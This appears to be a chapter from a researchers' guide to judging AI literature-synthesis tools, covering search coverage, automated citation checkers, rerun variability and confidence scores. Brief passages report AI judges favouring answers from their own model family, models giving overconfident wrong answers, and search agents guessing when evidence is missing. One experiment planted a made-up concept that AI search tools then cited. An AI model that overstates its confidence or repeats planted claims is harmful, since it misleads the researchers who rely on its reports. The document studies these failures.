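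The wording of the search also makes a large difference. *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies* (2026) had a language model write database searches for 81 systematic reviews. The searches found an average of 62% of the studies included in each review, but 35 searches found every study and 18 found none. With a better prompt for splitting the question into its parts, such as the patients and the treatment, the average rose to 87% and only three searches found none of the studies. This is hard to compare with Elicit's 39.5%, because a database search can return thousands of records for people to screen, while a synthesis tool has to narrow its results to the few dozen papers it will write about.

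Tools leave out more papers when they write the synthesis. When Chaganti skipped the search and gave the small model exactly the right papers, it cited only about 60% of them. Larger models also omit papers they have been given. Al Kalbani and colleagues gave three tools all 102 articles and asked for a synthesis. Codex cited 27 articles and left out five of the 18 that discuss the Spanish plume substantively. NotebookLM cited 41 and left out two of the 18. Claude Code cited all 18, but only by citing 79 articles in total.

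Some papers are also left out by chance, depending on when the user asks. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa put the same ten questions to Asta twice, four days apart. For one question, 21 of the 22 references in the first report appeared again in the second, but for another only 13 of 38 did.

### When partial coverage is enough

A researcher new to a subject wants the main ideas, the usual methods and a few good papers to start from, so she doesn't need all 20 nap trials. A tool that finds half the literature in ten minutes may serve her better than a search that takes two weeks. Lau and Golder recommend Elicit for this kind of work, including preliminary searches and estimating the cost of a review for a grant proposal.

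Some kinds of published review don't aim for full coverage either. In *Searching smarter, not harder*, Hunter, Booth and Wood (2026) used Scite and Undermind to review programmes that prepare patients for spinal surgery. Theirs was a realist review, which asks how a programme works and in what circumstances. They searched for papers that could test or improve particular parts of their explanation, a method called "berrypicking" because the searcher gathers useful items from many places instead of trying to find them all. For one part of the explanation, Scite returned seven papers and Undermind 23, and the team chose nine to read in full.

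They used two tools that work differently, read the papers themselves and followed the citations in the useful ones, which gave them a second chance to find what the first searches had missed. They judged the risk of losing relevant papers during the first screening to be minimal but didn't measure it.

Whether partial coverage is enough depends on the claim the researcher wants to make. One sound paper is enough to support the claim that at least one trial has found that naps improve recall, and no missing paper can make that claim false. To say that most trials find a benefit, or to estimate the average size of the effect, the researcher needs either nearly all the trials or a fair sample of them, and these tools don't reliably provide either. A narrative review, which discusses a subject without a fixed search method, often contains claims of both kinds, so partial coverage may be enough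 for only some of its paragraphs.

The tools' reports don't always reflect this difference. Al Kalbani and colleagues' prompt told the tools not to call anything a consensus unless the articles demonstrated it, yet NotebookLM, working from all 102 articles, reported "absolute consensus" on one theme. Readers have even less reason to believe such a phrase in a report based on half the literature.

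Claims that something has never been studied are the riskiest. If only one relevant paper exists, a search with 40% sensitivity has a 60% chance of missing it. If there are three, and the search has an independent 40% chance of finding each, it will miss all of them about 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). The risk is greater if all three are behind the same paywall, because a search that misses one will probably miss the others. Lau and Golder suggest using Elicit to check whether a planned review would be empty. One eligible study shows that it wouldn't be, but if Elicit finds none, the researcher still needs to search elsewhere before she writes that nobody has studied the question.

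## Can an automated checker read the sources in the researcher's place?

An automated checker can only partly replace the researcher's own reading. It can compare hundreds of claims with their cited sources in minutes and pick out the citations most likely to be wrong. But it needs the text of those sources, which it often can't get, and different checkers flag different citations. A checker is more useful for deciding which citations to read first than for measuring how many are wrong.

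### How a verifier scores a claim

A verifier takes a claim and a passage and returns a verdict on whether the passage supports the claim. Many also return a score from 0 to 1 that estimates the probability of support. Suppose a synthesis cites two studies for the claim that naps improve recall in older adults, one that tested recall and one that tested only reaction times. A good verifier might give the first 0.9 and the second 0.15. Whoever runs the verifier chooses a threshold, and the program flags every citation that scores below it.

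Some verifiers are small models trained for natural-language inference, the task of deciding whether one piece of text follows from another. Others, usually called language-model judges, are large language models given written instructions.

Small models can process only a little text at a time, so developers cut the source into overlapping windows. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) use windows of 600 characters, or roughly 100 words, and count a citation as supported if any window supports the claim. They warn that checking only the start of a passage makes the share of unsupported citations look several times higher than it is.

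The any-window rule can also make the verifier miss a qualification elsewhere in the paper. Suppose one paragraph of Ferreira's paper reports that naps improved recall, and another explains that everyone tested was a retired night-shift worker. The verifier could pass the claim about older adults in general on the basis of the first paragraph alone.

The threshold also affects the result. Chaganti counted a claim as supported if it scored at least 0.5. In one set of reports, 58% of claims passed at that threshold, compared with 67% at 0.3 and 49% at 0.7.

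### The verifier still needs the text

A verifier can check a citation on a researcher's behalf, but it needs access to the cited paper. *RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) describes a tool that takes a whole manuscript, looks for free copies of the cited papers and checks each citation against them. It found the full text of 57.6% of 992 references. The share was 86% in computer science and in physics, 52% in mathematics and 35% in biomedicine. Of the 421 papers it couldn't get, 231 had no free copy, 113 had one that the tool missed, and 77 had no identifier to search with.

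The tool can also mark a claim "Not Supported" when it has retrieved only part of the paper. Some reviewers who tried it noticed this with certain paywalled papers, where it had retrieved only the publicly visible first pages and didn't warn that the rest was missing. A researcher who trusted that verdict might discard a good citation.

Abstracts are easier to get than full texts. Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSciVerify*, retrieved abstracts for 94.9% of the 412 papers in a benchmark and full texts for 80.8%. But when they gave several models only the abstracts, the models made opposite mistakes. GPT-5.4 answered "not enough information" for 33% of the claims that the abstract supported. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "supports" for 34% of the claims that the abstract couldn't settle. So if a paper is paywalled and a checker can read only the abstract, it may flag a claim that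 the abstract supports or approve one that the abstract can't settle, depending on the model.

Sadeghi and colleagues checked the abstract first and searched the full text only when the abstract wasn't enough. This raised the F1 score from 82.2 for the best abstract-only model to 86.7, but the test had only 91 claims, so the gain amounts to about four claims.

The company that runs a synthesis tool is better placed than its users to check reports against their sources. Hirsch and colleagues avoided paywalls and broken downloads by checking each report against the text that the system had saved while searching. The company could do the same with papers it has licensed, including ones the user can't open. If the tool had retrieved only a paper's abstract, though, the check would be limited to that abstract.

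### The same citations, different verdicts

Goo and colleagues had four open models answer research questions, either alone or with the published prompts of OpenScholar and PaperQA2. They then ran five verifiers on the citations in the answers. The share of citations marked unsupported ranged from about 3% to 18%, depending mostly on how strict the verifier was. Two papers could therefore report very different error rates for the same tool just because they used different verifiers.

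The 3% comes from AttrScore-3B, a small model trained to judge citations, when it checked the models working alone. The OpenScholar and PaperQA2 versions scored a few points higher under every verifier, so not all of the range is due to the choice of verifier. Three verifiers also checked the same sample of 300 citations, which gives a cleaner comparison. AttrScore flagged 4.3% of them, GPT-4o flagged 6.7%, and DeBERTa-NLI, a small inference model, flagged 17.7%.

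AttrScore and GPT-4o gave the same verdict on 92% of these citations, but most of that agreement was on citations that both passed. The published percentages imply that AttrScore flagged 13 citations and GPT-4o flagged 20, with only five in common. Agreement on flags alone, calculated as twice the number of shared flags divided by the total number of flags, was 10/33, or 0.30. Across the three pairs of verifiers, this figure ranged from 0.27 to 0.30, while the equivalent figure for passes ranged from 0.90 to 0.96. The flag figures are rough because flags were rare, and the 95% confidence interval for AttrScore and GPT-4o runs from 0.08 to 0.50.

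Verifiers can also disagree about which claims are supported even when they find support for a similar number. Chaganti ran two small verifiers on 9,226 claims. One found support for 51% and the other for 52%, but they gave different verdicts on a quarter of the claims.

### How many of the flags are right?

Testing an automated checker requires citations that people have already labelled. Goo and colleagues used 208 claim-passage pairs from SciFact, a benchmark of expert-written scientific claims.

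| Verifier | Share of supported citations it passes (recall) | Share of unsupported citations it flags (specificity) |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| OpenScholar's citation judge | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| RAGAS, an evaluation toolkit | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 0.25 | 0.97 |

Suppose a synthesis has 100 citations, of which 10 are unsupported, and the verifiers perform as they did on SciFact.

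| | AttrScore-3B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Supported citations flagged | 9 | 49 |
| Unsupported citations flagged | 5 | 9 |
| Supported citations passed | 81 | 41 |
| Unsupported citations passed | 5 | 1 |

AttrScore gives the researcher only 14 citations to read but misses about half of the bad ones. GPT-4o catches nearly all of them, but she has to read 58 citations to find nine bad ones.

Before running either verifier, the researcher should be 90% confident in each citation. Her confidence should rise to about 95% if AttrScore passes the citation and fall to about 63% if AttrScore flags it. With GPT-4o, the figures are 98% and 84%. A flag from GPT-4o is weak evidence of a problem because GPT-4o flags so many good citations.

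A pass from a checker is weaker evidence when more of the citations in a synthesis are unsupported. If 40 of the 100 citations were unsupported, a rate within the range found in evaluations of deep-research tools, a citation that AttrScore passed would have only a 75% chance of being supported, compared with 90% for one that GPT-4o passed.

The verifiers in the table differ mainly in strictness. AttrScore, GPT-4o and DeBERTa-NLI discriminated about equally well on SciFact, scoring between 0.87 and 0.90 on the scale where guessing scores 0.5 and Ben, the imaginary reader, scored 0.75.

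But strictness doesn't explain all of the disagreement on the 300 citations. If AttrScore and GPT-4o had differed only in strictness, GPT-4o's 20 flags would have included all 13 of AttrScore's, but they included five.

### Correcting a measured error rate

If we know how often a verifier makes each kind of mistake, we can work back from the share of citations it flags to the share that are really unsupported. Let *q* be the share it flags and *r* the true share of unsupported citations. The catch rate is the share of unsupported citations that it flags, and the false-flag rate is the share of supported citations that it flags by mistake. Then

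*q* = *r* × catch rate + (1 − *r*) × false-flag rate,

and solving for *r* gives

*r* = (*q* − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate).

In the example above, AttrScore flags 14.4% of the citations before rounding. Its false-flag rate is 10% and its catch rate is 54%, so the true rate is (14.4 − 10) / (54 − 10), or 10%, which matches the example. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges.

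Here is what happens when we apply it to the 300 real citations, using the error rates from SciFact.

| Verifier | Share flagged | False-flag rate on SciFact | Catch rate on SciFact | "Corrected" share unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 4.3% | 10% | 54% | −13% |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 54% | 92% | −124% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 17.7% | 75% | 97% | −260% |

All three results are impossible. A verifier that wrongly flags 54% of supported citations can't flag only 6.7% of all citations, so GPT-4o must have wrongly flagged support far less often on these citations than on SciFact. One likely reason is that language models often stay close to the wording of the passages they cite, which makes support easier to recognise than in claims experts wrote in their own words.

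This also weakens part of Goo and colleagues' interpretation. They attribute much of the 18% figure to strict verifiers rejecting good citations, and point to DeBERTa-NLI's low recall on SciFact. They may be right, but the SciFact figures don't apply to these outputs, so we can't use them to tell how much of the 18% is due to false flags. For the same reason, the example with 100 citations illustrates the arithmetic but doesn't predict how AttrScore or GPT-4o would do on a particular report.

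The correction assumes that a verifier's error rates are the same on the labelled citations and the new ones. A verifier's error rates can differ even between two models answering the same questions. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had one model grade biology answers from two others. The gap between the grader's catch rate and its false-flag rate was 0.53 for Qwen 2.5's answers but only 0.18 for Gemma 3's. When Fiedler corrected both models' biology scores with the same error rates, one comparison ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence.

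The formula also divides by that gap, so a small gap magnifies any error. For DeBERTa-NLI the gap is 0.22 on SciFact, so an error of one percentage point in the share flagged becomes an error of about 4.5 points in the corrected rate.

A trustworthy correction therefore needs human labels for citations from the same tool, on similar questions. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, it took about 200 labels to get a confidence interval narrower than 10 points. With that many labels, the verifier may not be worth using. When Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on comparisons of chatbot answers, none gave a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels on a random sample would have. GPT-4.1-mini did give a more precise estimate on an easier benchmark.

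### A guarantee on the catch rate

Goo and colleagues also describe a way to set the threshold so that a verifier catches at least a chosen share of the unsupported citations, even if the verifier isn't very good. It uses a method called conformal prediction:

1. Collect *n* citations that people have found to be unsupported, and score each one with the verifier.
2. Choose α, the share of unsupported citations that you are willing to miss.
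3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and find the one in position *k*, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − α) rounded up to a whole number.
4. Flag every new citation that scores at or below that value.

With 99 known unsupported citations and α = 0.1, *k* is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the 90th lowest score becomes the threshold.

This works because a new unsupported citation drawn from the same population as the 99 is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked together. The rule flags it if it is among the lowest 90, so the probability of flagging it is 90/100. In general, the probability is *k*/(*n* + 1), which is at least 1 − α because *k* is rounded up. Ties don't lower this probability, since the rule also flags scores equal to the threshold.

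This argument holds for a verifier of any quality. One that gave random scores would also catch 90% of the unsupported citations, but only by flagging about 90% of all citations. A better verifier catches the same share with fewer false flags.

The "+ 1" matters when few cases are known. With 25 known cases and a 90% target, Goo and colleagues' rule caught 92% of unsupported citations on average, while using the 90th percentile of the known scores as the threshold caught 85%. With fewer than nine known cases, no threshold can guarantee 90%, because *k* would be larger than *n*.

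The guarantee is also an average over every set of known cases someone might have collected. With 99 cases, the true catch rate typically varies by about three points either way, so a particular threshold might catch 87% or 93%.

#### When the guarantee fails

The argument assumes that the known unsupported citations and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of their scores is equally likely. This assumption fails if the new unsupported citations are harder to spot than the known ones.

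Goo and colleagues set their threshold using wrong passages from QASA, a set of questions about research papers. These passages came from the right paper but didn't contain the evidence, and AttrScore gave them an average score of 0.20. The unsupported pairs in SciFact are harder to catch because the passage is closely related to the claim. They averaged 0.50, and the threshold that should have caught 90% of errors caught only 37% of them. Goo and colleagues expect real errors to fall between the two sets. An error like the Brandt citation, where the paper is about napping but tested the wrong thing, is probably closer to the SciFact pairs.

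The assumption could also fail for a new version of the tool or in another field. It could fail too if the tool already uses the same verifier to remove weak citations from its drafts, because the remaining errors would be those the verifier scores highly. Chaganti guarded against a similar problem by never grading a report with the verifier that had helped repair it.

Collecting more suitable errors and setting a new threshold restores the guarantee, but the researcher then has to check many more citations. At the original threshold of 0.42, the verifier flagged about 3% of OpenScholar's citations and 6% of PaperQA2's. Catching 90% of the hard SciFact errors required raising the threshold to 0.83, at which the verifier flagged about 46% of the tools' citations. In a report with 200 citations, the researcher would have to read about 92 of them instead of 6 to 12.

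Finding the errors takes work too. Goo and colleagues suggest labelling at least 200 flagged citations from the tool, but that sample would leave out unsupported citations that scored well, making the threshold too low. A random sample avoids this, but if one citation in ten is unsupported, finding 99 errors takes about 990 labels. A vendor could label that many, but a researcher with one report to check almost certainly couldn't.

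### How good are newer verifiers?

GPT-4o is now an old model. RefVerifier uses GPT-5.6 Terra, which can also label a claim "partially supported". Mocan and colleagues gave it the relevant passages from four benchmarks and measured how often its verdicts were right. The benchmarks don't have this label, so the researchers scored those verdicts in two ways.

| Benchmark | Accuracy if "partially" counts as supported | Accuracy if "partially" counts as not enough information |
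|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 91% | 65% |
| SCitance | 78% | 60% |
| Citation-Integrity | 72% | 32% |
| SciCiteVal | 66% | 39% |

The choice changes accuracy by 18 to 40 points. Citation-Integrity is probably the most relevant to a literature synthesis, because it contains real citations from biomedical papers, with errors that include oversimplification as well as plain contradictions. SCitance is easier, because a language model made its false claims by negating true ones, which often leaves an obvious clue.

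Automated checkers can also fail to find the right evidence. On 100 claims from Citation-Integrity, GPT-5.6 Terra was right 72% or 73% of the time when given the correct passages, depending on how much reasoning it did. Its accuracy fell to between 59% and 64% when it had to use passages found by RefVerifier's search. The deployed version of the tool, which gives the model the whole text at once, pointed to the right passage 98% of the time in abstracts but only 68% in full papers.

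Mocan and colleagues also tested the complete tool on eight manuscripts. It took a median of 11 minutes per manuscript in live use, and its verdicts matched those of a human annotator for 71% of 145 citations. In most of the mismatches, the tool rated a citation as partially supported and the annotator rated it as supported. Nearly all the citations in these manuscripts were sound, so the test provides little evidence of how many bad ones the tool would catch.

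The 71% also reflects how hard it is to define support. In Hirsch and colleagues' study, the human annotators often disagreed with each other too. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.71 among the annotators and 0.62 between the automated method and the final human labels. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) found that ambiguous examples and labelling errors in benchmarks can change which verifier ranks highest.

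Verifiers do better when they have the whole source and are checking a straightforward summary of it. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), an annotator labelled 492 sentences from summaries. The best language-model judge, Qwen3-32B, disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of them, depending on the benchmark, and the weakest, Llama 3.1 8B, on up to 29%.

Choosing the largest model doesn't reliably help. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) gave ten AI judges the same evidence for general factual claims, and none was best on all three datasets. The largest of three Qwen models was the best of them on one dataset and the worst on another. A researcher choosing a checker would learn more from testing candidates on a few citations from her own field than from a ranking.

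### Does a model miss its own mistakes?

It seems unwise to let GPT check a synthesis that GPT wrote. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, tested this worry with GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They planted a false fact in the source passages for each of 275 questions. For example, they changed a reported 48% rise in attendance at women's basketball games to 35%. Each model wrote answers from the altered passages, and then all three checked every answer against the originals, without being told about the change.

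When an answer simply repeated the planted fact, the judges caught it about 85% of the time. On average, models were 0.5 percentage points less likely to catch a planted error in their own answers than the other two models were, with a confidence interval from 2.7 points less to 1.7 points more likely. This average may hide differences between models, since GPT and Grok each did nearly four points worse on their own answers, which could be chance, while Gemini did six points better.

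This is good evidence that a model given the source doesn't check its own writing more leniently. But the mistakes came from the altered passages, not from the models, so the experiment couldn't detect whether a model that misreads a sentence about confidence intervals while writing might misread it again while checking.

The risk is greater when the judge relies on its general knowledge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges inflated the scores of models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company or family, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. A verifier that can't access a cited paper and relies on its general knowledge instead could make the same kind of mistake.

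Using a verifier from another company may not add much protection. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Qwen judge and a Gemma judge gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of the 124 claims that both got wrong. Gemma's errors were more similar to the Qwen judge's than a smaller Qwen model's were. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) looked at judges choosing the better of two chatbot answers. The errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different Gemini models. The correlation was only 0.07 between leading models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download.

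Suppose two verifiers each miss 15% of unsupported citations. If their errors were independent, both would miss about 2% of those citations (0.15 × 0.15). With a correlation of 0.07, both would miss about 3%, and with a correlation of 0.42, nearly 8%. These correlations come from a different task, so the figures may not apply to citations. But a researcher who wants a second automated opinion should look for a verifier that has made different mistakes from the first on labelled examples, even if both come from the same company.

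## What can be inferred without opening any source?

A reader can learn a fair amount about how well a tool works on average, but much less about which claims in a particular report are wrong. Signals such as disagreement between repeated runs can help her decide which claims to doubt first, but they easily miss an error the tool makes every time.

### Asking the same question again

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same question can lead to different searches, papers and conclusions. If a claim appears in one report but not the next, the evidence for it may be thin, or the tool may have found it by luck.

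Leon and Kudelka (2026), in *Auditing GenAI Literature Search Workflows*, tested four widely available AI tools. They asked the tools for papers in ordinary language. They also had the tools write Boolean searches, which combine keywords with words such as AND and OR, and ran these in Scopus, a large index of papers. They kept up to 20 records from each of sixteen runs and checked whether each record's DOI worked, whether its details were correct, and how much the results changed between runs. They compared the results with a librarian's search of Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar.

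Requests in ordinary language often returned fewer than 20 records, with recurring errors and little overlap with the librarian's results. The Boolean method produced a larger share of traceable records, but the results still changed from run to run. Tay explains that an identical Boolean search normally returns identical results, so the tools probably wrote a different search each time. A researcher can avoid this variation by saving and reusing the search.

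Some of the change may be harmless, because two runs can return different lists even when every study on both is relevant. The audit's final set contained 37 studies, and two runs that each picked 20 of those at random would share only about 11.

Full reports can vary even more than lists of papers. In *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents*, Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2026) made one part of a research agent more random at a time and kept the rest as predictable as possible. When the agent's reasoning was more random in its first step, two runs on the same question gave different final answers 59% of the time. Each report contained about 89 findings and seven citations, and a typical pair shared roughly 13 findings and three citations. With the same randomness in the third step instead, the answers differed 32% of the time.

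This variation can be hard to notice. Li (*Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, 2026) asked a company's search assistant 739 questions about product documentation, ten times each. The answers stayed similar in meaning, but for 18.5% of the questions the assistant found the correct page in some runs and missed it in others. A researcher who reruns a synthesis should compare the individual claims and citations, because the overall message may look the same even if the evidence has changed.

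Rewording the question is a slightly different test from rerunning it. A rerun changes only the tool's random choices, while a reworded question might lead the tool to search for "daytime sleep" instead of "nap" and find a new group of trials. In the conference talk *Does Agentic Deep Search Converge?* (2026), Tay described testing Undermind and another search tool both ways. Tay later called the results "interestingly wrong" but had not yet written them up.

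### Why a stable answer can be wrong

Rerunning the assistant reveals only errors that vary between runs. If a paywall hides a trial, or the model always misreads a certain kind of table, every run will probably contain the same error. In Li's test, the assistant missed the correct page in all ten runs for 30.6% of the questions and in only some of the runs for 18.5%, so for most of the questions with a miss, another run wouldn't have helped.

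Runs can often agree on a wrong answer. When Zhai and colleagues added randomness only to the summaries in the third step, two runs gave the same answer 72% of the time, but the average run was right only 34% of the time. Two runs can't both be right more often than the average run is, so at least 38% of pairs, more than half of those that agreed, agreed on something other than the correct answer.

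The most consistent tool may not be the most accurate. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* tested how nine free tools handled 15 retracted papers. ChatGPT 4 was the most consistent, with conflicting answers to only 2.67% of repeated queries. ChatGPT 5 handled the most papers correctly, but only eight of the 15. Consensus was the least consistent, at 25.33%, and there was no paper for which it answered every question correctly.

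It is still reasonable to use reruns. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) cites earlier work in which taking the majority answer from several attempts improved accuracy on reasoning problems. This works when a model's mistakes differ between attempts and its correct answers agree. Arithmetic mistakes often differ in this way, but a paper missed in one attempt is likely to be missed in the others. It seems sensible to treat a claim that disappears on a rerun as suspect, and to become only slightly more confident in one that stays.

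### Asking a second tool

Agreement between two tools is good evidence only if they would probably have made different mistakes. Suppose, hypothetically, that 80% of one tool's claims are right, and that a second tool repeats 70% of the right ones. If the second tool works independently, it might repeat only 5% of the wrong ones, and a claim that both tools make is then 98% likely to be right. If it draws on the same papers and a similar model, it might repeat half of the wrong ones, and the likelihood falls to 85%, although the agreement looks the same to the reader.

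Many literature tools share their sources. Elicit and Consensus both draw on OpenAlex and PubMed as well as Semantic Scholar, according to Di Febo and colleagues. Tay notes that both use only the titles and abstracts of most paywalled papers, so both could miss a limitation that appears only in the full text. The underlying models can also favor similar papers, as in the experiment where eleven models kept citing largely the same ones from a shared pool.

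AI search tools can all repeat the same false claim. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers invented a concept and posted about it on sites that AI search tools often cite. Within a week, four tools were citing it. Most of the other topics they tried didn't spread this way. But anyone who had checked those four tools against each other would have found that all four supported a concept that didn't exist.

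Tools can also omit the same papers. The five tools tested by Al Kalbani and colleagues all missed the same 45 Spanish plume articles, and Codex found at least 25 of those after it logged in to a university library. Five reports that mention no contrary trial are therefore weak evidence that there isn't one. Estimates of missing papers based on the overlap between two searches have a similar weakness, because they usually assume that the searches are independent.

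When two AI tools make the same claim, it helps to check which papers they cite. If both cite the same paper, their agreement suggests that the paper says roughly what they report, though both could misread it in the same way. If they cite separate trials by separate teams, their agreement is also some evidence that the claim is true.

A contradiction between two tools is usually more useful than agreement. If one tool reports that naps improve recall and another reports no effect, at least one of them has made a mistake or left out a condition, and the researcher knows which claim to look into.

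### How confident is the model?

Software can give each claim a confidence score by asking the model for one or by computing it from the probabilities the model assigned to the words in the claim. Users of commercial tools can rarely see those probabilities, but they can always ask the model for a score.

There is little direct evidence on how well such scores work for long, cited reports. *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (2026) explains that open-ended questions have no reference answers for calibrating a model's confidence. This makes it hard to measure confidence that a claim is true. Measuring confidence that the cited paper supports the claim should be easier, because an evaluator can compare the two.

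The measurement closest to a literature synthesis comes from *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), which looked at 100 claims in biographies.

| Result of the check | Claims | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 83 | 92% |
| Contradicted | 5 | 83% |
| Not enough evidence to tell | 12 | not reported |

A randomly chosen supported claim had an 88% chance of getting more confidence than a randomly chosen contradicted one. This is better than the 75% for Ben, the imaginary reader from earlier. But five contradicted claims are too few for a reliable estimate, and the calculation leaves out the 12 undecided ones. The undecided claims may matter most for a synthesis, because a badly chosen citation often doesn't contradict the claim. Brandt's paper on reaction times, for example, contains nothing about recall.

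Even if the ranking held up in a larger test, the numbers could still mislead readers. A reader who saw "83%" beside a claim would probably not suspect that the claim was one of the worst in the report.

Other tests have also found that models give wrong answers with high confidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models from six leading AI companies to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Of 167 wrong answers, 120 were rated about 80 or higher and only 15 were rated below 50. A reader who distrusted every answer rated below 80 would have caught only 28% of the errors. In *VIALS* (2026), a test of interpreting life-science images, no model got more than 30% of its high-confidence answers right.

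Faulty answer keys can cause part of this apparent overconfidence. When the biography study's researchers checked a separate set of short factual questions, they found that the automatic grader had marked several correct answers as wrong. It rejected "Hazell", for example, because the key said "James Hazell". Fixing these errors raised measured accuracy by three or four points and made the models look much better calibrated. But a few such errors wouldn't explain an accuracy of 30%.

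Deep research may also make overconfidence worse. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' confidence consistently exceeded their success rate under all three methods it tested. It also cites a survey which observed that stated confidence becomes more inflated as an agent accumulates material, as a deep-research tool does when it reads dozens of papers. The confidence scores were still useful for ranking, but they would have to be adjusted against known results before anyone could use them as probabilities.

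*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) warns that standard calibration measures can reward a model that does what Ana did, so a vendor could advertise well-calibrated scores without solving this problem. A buyer should instead ask about discrimination, which is how well the scores separate correct claims from incorrect ones.

If a report admits no gaps, that is also weak evidence that it has none. *Demystifying Deep Search* (Song and Liu) found that strong search agents usually guess when the evidence they need is missing.

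### What a benchmark says about the next report

Suppose a benchmark finds that the cited papers support 80% of a tool's claims. If the errors fell at random, about 95% of reports with 50 claims would have between 69% and 91% of their claims supported. In practice, a tool does better on some topics than on others. If its true rate varied between topics with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the range would widen to between 58% and nearly 100%. The benchmark's average would still be right, but a researcher could infer little from it about a particular report.

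Coverage can vary even more. In Lau and Golder's four health reviews, Elicit's sensitivity for fertility treatment was 30 points above its average, so the average would have been a poor guide to that question. The AI Search Evidence Wiki, which collects findings about these tools and links to the evidence, has a similar warning about Consensus. One study reported high precision on a tissue engineering question, but broader comparisons don't support expecting the same in other fields.

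A tool's score also has to come from the same settings the researcher is using. GPT-5.4 cited far less accurately when allowed more tool calls, so a score for a tool's quick mode may be almost useless for judging its deep mode. A tool that does well at one task can also do badly at another. Al Kalbani and colleagues tested tools on finding articles, interpreting them, synthesising them and proposing new research, and no tool was best at all four.

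Researchers often test a model through its API, which lets other programs use the model, but the API can behave differently from the product users see. *OpenAI's API Only Partly Matched ChatGPT's Citations, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that the API cited the same websites as ChatGPT more often than it cited the same pages. A citation score measured through the API might therefore not apply to ChatGPT.

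Small differences between tools may also be luck. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus ran AI agents many times on the same coding tasks and found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. If literature tools vary as much, a three-point lead in a single run isn't a good reason to choose one over another.

### Published scores are often out of date

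A tool may be running on a different model by the time a researcher reads an evaluation of it. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields including medicine, law, coding, education and science. It measured how far each model was behind the best one available at the time of testing, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

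The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about four points a year. In 185 of the 3,868 papers from 2026, the best model tested was GPT-3.5 or older.

The 10.45 figure depends heavily on guesses about when the tests took place. Only 18.4% of the papers with full text available gave a date, and for most of the others Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing happened 180 days before publication. If it happened earlier, the best model of the time would have been weaker and the gap smaller. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and could be scored, the median gap was 3.52 points. These figures measure how far the tested model trailed the best one available on the day of the test, so someone reading the paper a year later also has to account for models released since.

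An old score isn't necessarily wrong, and Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any of the tests. Queen and Zou (2026) did something close to a rerun in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retesting 50 well-known findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They estimate that by September 2026, 44% of the findings had largely disappeared, 34% had weakened, 16% had held up, and 6% had become stronger.

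Invented references were among the problems that had mostly disappeared. In a 2023 study, 55% of the works that ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews were fake. Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rarely invented a reference. Topaz and colleagues found a much higher rate for models released in 2026, but those models had to supply one particular reference, while a model writing a review can choose papers it can recall reliably.

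Comparison with an outdated model can also make a tool look better. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, Turner (2026) objects that the leading model OpenScholar beat at avoiding invented citations was GPT-4o, which was long out of date when the results appeared in a journal.

Readers can't assume, however, that newer models are better at everything. The findings that persisted in Queen and Zou's study mostly concerned models' preferences and judgement. In Onweller and colleagues' tests of deep research, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both cited less accurately than the versions before them. An old figure for how often models invent references is probably too high for current models, but an old figure for unsupported claims could be too high or too low.

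### Testing the tool on a familiar topic

A researcher can get a more relevant record of the tool's accuracy by asking it about something she already knows. Suppose the sleep researcher has spent ten years studying caffeine. She can ask for a synthesis on caffeine and sleep and check it largely from memory. She can run this test on the current version of the tool, with the settings and library access she plans to use for her question about naps. A published benchmark is unlikely to match all of these conditions.

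The test works best if she writes down what she expects before she runs it, because a fluent report may remind her of the papers it includes and make her forget the ones it leaves out. Her list should include obscure papers, studies that found no effect and a few details that people often get wrong.

Some of what she learns should carry over to naps. If the tool turns "may" into "does", ignores sample sizes or cites the right paper for the wrong finding, it will probably do the same on a neighbouring subject. If it handles caffeine well, that is encouraging, but there are several reasons why it might do worse on naps:

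- The caffeine literature may be easier to reach. Tay expects Consensus to have good access to full texts in fields such as genomics and computer science, where many papers are free, and much less in the humanities and many of the social sciences.
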